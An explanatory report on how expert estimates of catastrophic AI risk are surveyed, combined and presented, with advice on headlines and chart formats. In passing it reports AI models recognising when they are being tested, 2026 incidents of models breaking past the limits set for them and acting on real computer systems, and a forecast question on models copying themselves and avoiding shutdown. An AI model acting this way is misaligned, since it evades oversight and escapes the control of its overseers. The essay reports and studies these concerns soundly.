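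They also see reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers zero and is wrong, which discourages very low answers.

They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. They still consider forecasts of AI's test results or economic effects useful, because people can check them.

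Friedman and Zeckhauser's marble example suggests one reply, which is that refusing to state a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. If a safeguard is worth having whenever the risk is above 2%, a government that rejects it and has no other objection is acting as if the risk were below 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor can partly answer this because they do have another objection. They argue that a state needs reasons it can defend in public before it limits people's freedom. But that argument is about who must justify what, and it doesn't show that the risk is small.

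A reader commenting on the essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. The reader accepted that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, and asked whether they shouldn't also be helpful if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to discuss reasons the risk might be underestimated, because the people calling for restrictions were the ones relying on high estimates. This is reasonable as a rule for debate, but a government needs to know those reasons too. Track records are also slow to reveal an underestimate. A forecaster who gives a probability of one in a million to events that really happen once in 10,000 times will usually make thousands of forecasts before one of the events happens.

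Another comment identified a problem that better forecasting would not solve. A policymaker needs to know how much an action would change the risk. If astronomers were sure of deflecting any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but people would still need to watch for asteroids. One can at least estimate the asteroid risk if people do nothing, but there is no such baseline for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 5% may already be assuming a great deal of safety work, and rarely says how much.

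The critics have a strong case that no survey median can justify a costly restriction by itself. Their case for ruling restrictions out is weaker, because unreliable estimates may be too low as well as too high.

Their later work focuses less on the estimates and more on how societies adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to measure progress toward it. They still think that people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will slow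 its effects. They want a broad set of defenses centered on society's resilience, with making AI systems pursue the right goals as only one part.

Kapoor and colleagues support these positions without relying on an estimate of extinction risk. Resilience also meets the test that Narayanan and Kapoor set in 2024, since a country that can withstand cyberattacks and epidemics is better off whether or not AI threatens human survival. It partly meets the reader's test, because some of the same defenses would help if the risk were high. They would be of little use against an AI system that could defeat all of them, which people with the highest estimates expect.

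### Belief and plausibility

Other critics of p(doom) would keep the numbers but ask for more of them. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance matters far more for AI.

Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three, you might say the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But you know of only one star among the six sides, so the evidence for a star amounts to one in six, or 17%, which Lohn calls the belief. Only two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars, and the plausibility of a star is four in six, or 67%. The gap of 50 percentage points comes from the three sides you haven't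 seen.

An expert on AI could likewise divide 100% among certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the division is 17%, 33% and 50%. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out. So an expert who says "25%" may have weighed a lot of evidence and arrived at 25%, 75% and 0%, or she may know almost nothing and have arrived at 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%. The plausibility of a catastrophe, which is the first number plus ignorance, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

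People who give very different probabilities may also agree about part of the evidence. Lohn cites a study in which a skeptical group put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups could have the same belief of 0.05% in catastrophe if the skeptics had strong evidence against it (49.95%) and the concerned group had hardly any (0.15%). They would then disagree only about the evidence for safety. The forecasters' written reasons suggest that the real groups disagreed about the evidence for danger as well, but nobody had asked them the questions that would show this.

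Lohn also explains how to combine experts' judgments, using an example of two unreliable witnesses to a murder. An 80% reliable witness accuses a colonel, and a 75% reliable witness accuses a professor. The chance that only the first is reliable is 20% (80% of 25%), the chance that only the second is reliable is 15%, and the chance that neither is reliable is 5%. The remaining 60% is conflict, because the witnesses can't both be right. Yager's rule counts conflict as ignorance, so the belief in the colonel's guilt is 20%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which raises that belief to 50%.

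For AI, he imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The results depend on what the rest of each expert's 100% means:

| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
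| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's and Yager's rules treat experts as independent sources, so two weak pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger one. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have read the same material, and its result lies between their probabilities.

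Lohn concedes that having several rules with such varied results is an important shortcoming. Experts may also be worse at judging belief and plausibility than at judging probabilities, which they have practiced more. An official still has to decide what to do. If a safeguard is worthwhile only when the probability of catastrophe is above 7%, she can't decide whether to adopt it from a belief of 5.2% and a plausibility of 75%, because nobody knows which side of 7% the probability is on.

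His practical advice is easier to defend than the mathematics. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions take little effort to ask, and the answers would distinguish an expert who has good reasons for a low estimate from one who can't imagine the danger.

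### Asking practitioners for their own limit

A survey can also ask people how much risk they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran such a survey between April 30 and July 15, 2026, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked for the US government.

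The practitioners surveyed estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and the highest chance that society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. 35% set that limit below 1%, 12% would accept a chance of 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name a limit. Practitioners who gave the same estimate of the danger could therefore still disagree about what to do.

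The report's most quoted finding is that 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. That is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111. People chose from ranges, such as 1% to under 5%, so someone who estimated the risk at 2% and would accept 4% counted as "at" the limit, although the risk was below it. Only 45% of the 56 chose a higher range for the risk than for the limit, while 16% chose the same range and 39% chose a lower one. The figures show that many of these practitioners thought the risk unacceptable, but not that most did.

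The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gives the 61% figure without saying that it comes from only half of the respondents. It also says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the report, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave, and the middle half of their answers ran from 15% to 75%. A chart title in the report's appendix says that "most" respondents put the risk above their threshold, but only 45% did.

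The institute recruited respondents through professional networks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people who consider AI an important issue are probably overrepresented. Even so, the institute asked a better question than most surveys do. An official who knows only that a colleague puts the risk at 3% can't predict what that colleague will support, but could if they also knew that the colleague's limit was 1%.

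### Official assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report is the nearest thing AI has to a climate assessment. About 100 experts write it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Around 30 countries nominate advisers, but governments don't have to approve the text line by line, as they do with the climate panel's summaries. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

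Both editions describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that the AI of the time was not capable of this. It said opinions on the next several years varied greatly, with some experts considering loss of control implausible, some considering it likely, and some seeing a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm could be severe. The 2026 edition again judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, but said they were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. It added that models had become more likely to recognize when they were being tested, which makes tests less reliable.

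Neither edition gives a probability of its own. This avoids the false consensus that a single median would suggest, and it separates what experts largely agreed on (what existing systems could do) from what they didn't (what comes next). But calling each of three groups "some" doesn't show whether they are equal in size or one is large and two are small, so the wording risks false balance. Officials also have no figure to compare with a threshold of 2% or 7%. A sentence on how the answers were distributed in existing surveys would have helped with both problems.

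The judgment about current systems can also go out of date between editions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents from July and August 2026 in which AI models broke through the limits people had set for them and acted against real computer systems. None was a permanent loss of control, but they happened only months after the second edition appeared.

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a separate 40-member body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its task is to summarize existing research every year in a way that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any. Under that mandate, the panel can choose how to express disagreement and doesn't have to estimate probabilities.

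## Ways to report the spread and its causes

A report that some experts fear losing control of AI and others don't is of little use to an official unless it also explains why they differ. If the experts expect different things from AI over the next few years, she can wait and see who was right, but waiting won't help much if they trust different kinds of argument.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most thorough attempt to find the causes of the disagreement. The attempt followed the 2022 persuasion tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated for months but barely changed their views. Some readers suspected that the two sides had never properly engaged with each other, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together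 to find out what evidence would change their minds.

Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were skeptics who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other 11, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It began its search for them with suggestions from Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

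The participants read, wrote forecasts, argued online and met an opponent by video every two weeks. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest after | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

At the end, the most worried skeptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the debate itself probably had even less effect than the medians suggest.

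Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists closely resembled the other side's own. Beliefs often shift this little outside AI too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars looked back on their own adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as "complicated".

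### Looking for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 candidates, nearly all of which would have answers by 2030. They made forecasts on the few dozen most promising.

The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues show its effect on two participants, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

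| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which combine to about 22% using the geometric mean of odds. At that probability, the expected gap between them is 21.7 points, only one point smaller than in 2023. By the researchers' own logarithmic measure, the best question anyone found would be expected to reduce this pair's disagreement by about 5%.

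In percentage points, the gap would narrow only if METR found nothing, because Yael would then worry a little less. If METR did find the abilities, the gap would widen. But the finding would bring the group medians closer as a ratio. It would raise the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1% and leave the concerned median at 25%, so the ratio between them would fall from 250 to 25. The median skeptic gave the finding only a 1% chance, however.

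Each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned trusted five named AI alignment researchers. If at least three of those five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs.

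Some much-discussed questions had little bearing on participants' estimates of catastrophe. Whether the US economy grew by more than 4% a year would not change the median participant's estimate in either group. Whether AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 would make only a small difference. The concerned group's median estimate was 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, and the skeptics' was 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. The median concerned participant gave AI a 10% chance of solving such problems by then, and the median skeptic gave it 20%. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations. If the participants meant what they said in 2023, this should have changed their opinion of AI's abilities far more than their estimates of catastrophe.

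### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides came much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. The list included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, all because of AI. The median probabilities that at least one would happen were:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
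| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(These are separate medians, so they needn't add up to the total.)

Adding milder outcomes closed most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the skeptics'. For the wider list of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period then closed most of the remaining gap.

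A headline reporting that both sides see a 30% to 40% chance of disaster would be accurate but give a false impression of consensus. The concerned participants expected nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics expected most of it afterwards, and that difference matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do now.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics thought weak robots, slow adoption and many uncommon tasks that still need people would hold AI back. They also thought that killing everyone is very hard and that society would react to early harm. The concerned group thought advanced AI could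 easily develop goals that lead to extinction, and doubted that companies would be careful enough.

The two groups based these forecasts on different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

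The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so their answers can't show how common either view is. The answers are better evidence of what the two sides disagree about, and little of that disagreement concerned anything the participants expected to learn by 2030.

### Tools, agents and workplaces

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) found a similar pattern in public debate. The study used language models to break the arguments of Lex Fridman's podcast guests into separate premises, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about current facts.

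Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used a questionnaire to look for such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. He describes two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

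Answers to these questions were correlated, which is the evidence for two outlooks, but this doesn't mean the respondents split into two camps. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, academics averaged 2.93 on whether we can always switch AI off, which is close to neutral. AI safety researchers averaged 1.29, but there were only about ten of them, and most came from one AI safety fellowship.

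Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and their own survival. He concludes that safety advocates should explain the basic concepts better. That may help, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about the subject. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration also kept their low estimates after learning the arguments well.

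Where researchers work may also affect their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about AI that could do AI research. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to such automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

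The interviewees offered explanations for the divide that cast doubt on both sides. Company researchers have seen progress firsthand, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics don't have that incentive, but one interviewee said that anyone who raises such scenarios at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviews suggest possible reasons for a divide, but they included only seven current company researchers and nine academics, none chosen at random, which is too few to measure its size.

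### Six formats

Someone reporting expert estimates can choose among several formats, each of which leaves something out:

| Format | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer as a dot | Clusters, gaps and extremes | Reasons, and how sure each person is |
| Shares of people above stated levels | How common high and low estimates are | Differences between one level and the next |
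| Results by group | Whether the kind of expert matters | Disagreement within each group |
| Conditional forecasts | Whether people disagree about what is coming or about how dangerous it would be | How likely each condition is |
| Named positions with reasons | Why people disagree | How many people hold each position |
| Statements nearly all sides accept | What is not in dispute | The dispute |

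For a small group, plotting each person's forecast as a dot keeps the most information. Rosenberg and colleagues did this for every crux and colored the dots by group, so readers can see where the groups overlap. But each dot shows only a person's best guess and leaves out their uncertainty. For the institute's later panel of AI experts, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that roughly half of the variation came from people's uncertainty about their own forecasts and the other half from disagreement between people. When the forecast is a date or a quantity, a line through each dot can show that person's range.

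The share of respondents who put the risk at or above a given level is easier to fit into a sentence, but it depends on the level chosen. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 47% put the risk at 10% or more and about 5% put it above 70%. A writer could alarm readers by giving only the first figure or reassure them by giving only the second, so it is better to give both.

Group medians can misrepresent what most members think. In the adversarial collaboration, six of the concerned group's 11 members thought catastrophe would be less likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070, since such growth would suggest that people could control powerful AI. Yet the group's median estimate of catastrophe was higher with such growth (26%) than without it (about 20%).

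Conditional forecasts come closest to separating the causes of a disagreement. The institute's panel in 2026, for example, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. But such a forecast can describe either how an event would change the risk or how news of the event would change the forecaster's estimate. New safety laws might reduce the danger, yet a forecaster could reasonably raise her estimate on hearing that a government had passed them, because something alarming may have prompted them. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants answered in the second way, so their figures don't show which events would make the world safer.

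The best way to explain why experts disagree is to describe the positions of named experts. Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun's argument with Roman Yampolskiy's. LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and points out that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Readers learn far more from these reasons than from the figures "below 0.01%" and "above 99.9%", but presenting two opposing experts can also create false balance.

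Claims that experts agree need the most care. Field lists as a point of "broad consensus" that some AI systems, now or in the future, may deserve moral concern for their own welfare, but only 57% of his respondents agreed. More of them, 77%, thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though nearly a quarter still didn't agree. Field and colleagues report that almost all of their interviewees favored measures to make AI development more transparent, but were split on fixed "red lines" that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies. An official could act on transparency without waiting for the experts to agree on red lines.

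No format does everything, but shares and reasons go well together, because shares show how many people hold a view and reasons show why.

### One sentence rewritten

"AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%" is a typical summary of the 2023 survey. It gives a whole profession one opinion, has no date and leaves out disempowerment, which was half of the question. A more accurate headline would be:

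> AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put risk of AI ending or disempowering humanity at median 5%, but 47% said at least 10%

This is long for a headline, and it still leaves out that the question had no deadline, that the disempowerment had to be permanent and severe, and how widely the answers ranged. An editor who cut "or disempowering" to save space could exaggerate the risk of extinction. One reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2023 project thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. By that estimate, the shorter headline would overstate the risk of extinction several times over.

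Two sentences leave room for the deadline and the full spread:

> In October 2023, 1,321 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal estimated the chance that AI will ever cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but 47% said 10% or more, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The word "median" should stay. 80,000 Hours wrote that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction "on average", although 3% was the median. Many readers will take an average to be the mean, which in the 2023 survey was 16.2%. The two sentences don't reveal that most of the people invited never replied, that a different wording gave a different median, or why anyone chose their number. A paragraph can include all of that:

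In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 15% of those it reached took part. It asked 1,321 of them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The median answer was 5%. Out of every 100 people, 53 said less than 10%, about 42 said between 10% and 70%, and about five said more than 70%. AI Impacts asked a different group how likely human inability to control AI is to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. It did not ask for reasons. In a smaller study the same year, people with low estimates doubted that AI could kill everyone this century, while people with high estimates expected AI to develop dangerous goals and doubted that companies would be careful enough.

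Even the paragraph leaves out other kinds of forecaster, such as the superforecasters, whose median for extinction alone was 0.38%. It gives no separate figures for extinction and disempowerment because the survey combined them. The reasons it gives come from different people, so they may not be the ones the 1,321 researchers had in mind.

### Two objections

Editors who worry that readers won't absorb a distribution can report it in a few plain numbers. Many readers probably won't study a chart of 1,321 dots, and people often guess wrongly about what lies inside a range, but the headline above adds only two percentages to the usual 5%, and "53 out of every 100" requires no knowledge of statistics. In the experiments on economists' opinions, readers also did better with counts alone than with counts and quotations, though those experiments counted people for and against a claim, not people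 above and below 10%.

The other objection is that a chart of every answer gives careless answers the same weight as careful ones, and some answers are certainly careless. Even in the adversarial collaboration, where people spent dozens of hours on the subject, one skeptic's estimate rose only because the original contained a typing error. The 2023 survey took respondents only about 16 minutes.

Averaging doesn't solve this problem, because a mean also counts every answer equally and hides the careless ones. A median limits the effect of a few extreme answers, but a chart can show the median too. The stronger objection is that readers notice a single dot at 99% more than fifty at 5%, so a chart of a large survey should come with the shares.

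Organizers can also show how much effort went into each answer. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their METR question twice in almost the same words, once for a ten-minute forecast and once for a forecast of about an hour. The concerned group's median probability that METR would find the dangerous abilities was 40% in the quick version and 25% in the longer one. The longer forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate, but readers would want to know which kind they were looking at. Organizers could show quick and considered answers in different colors without having to remove any.
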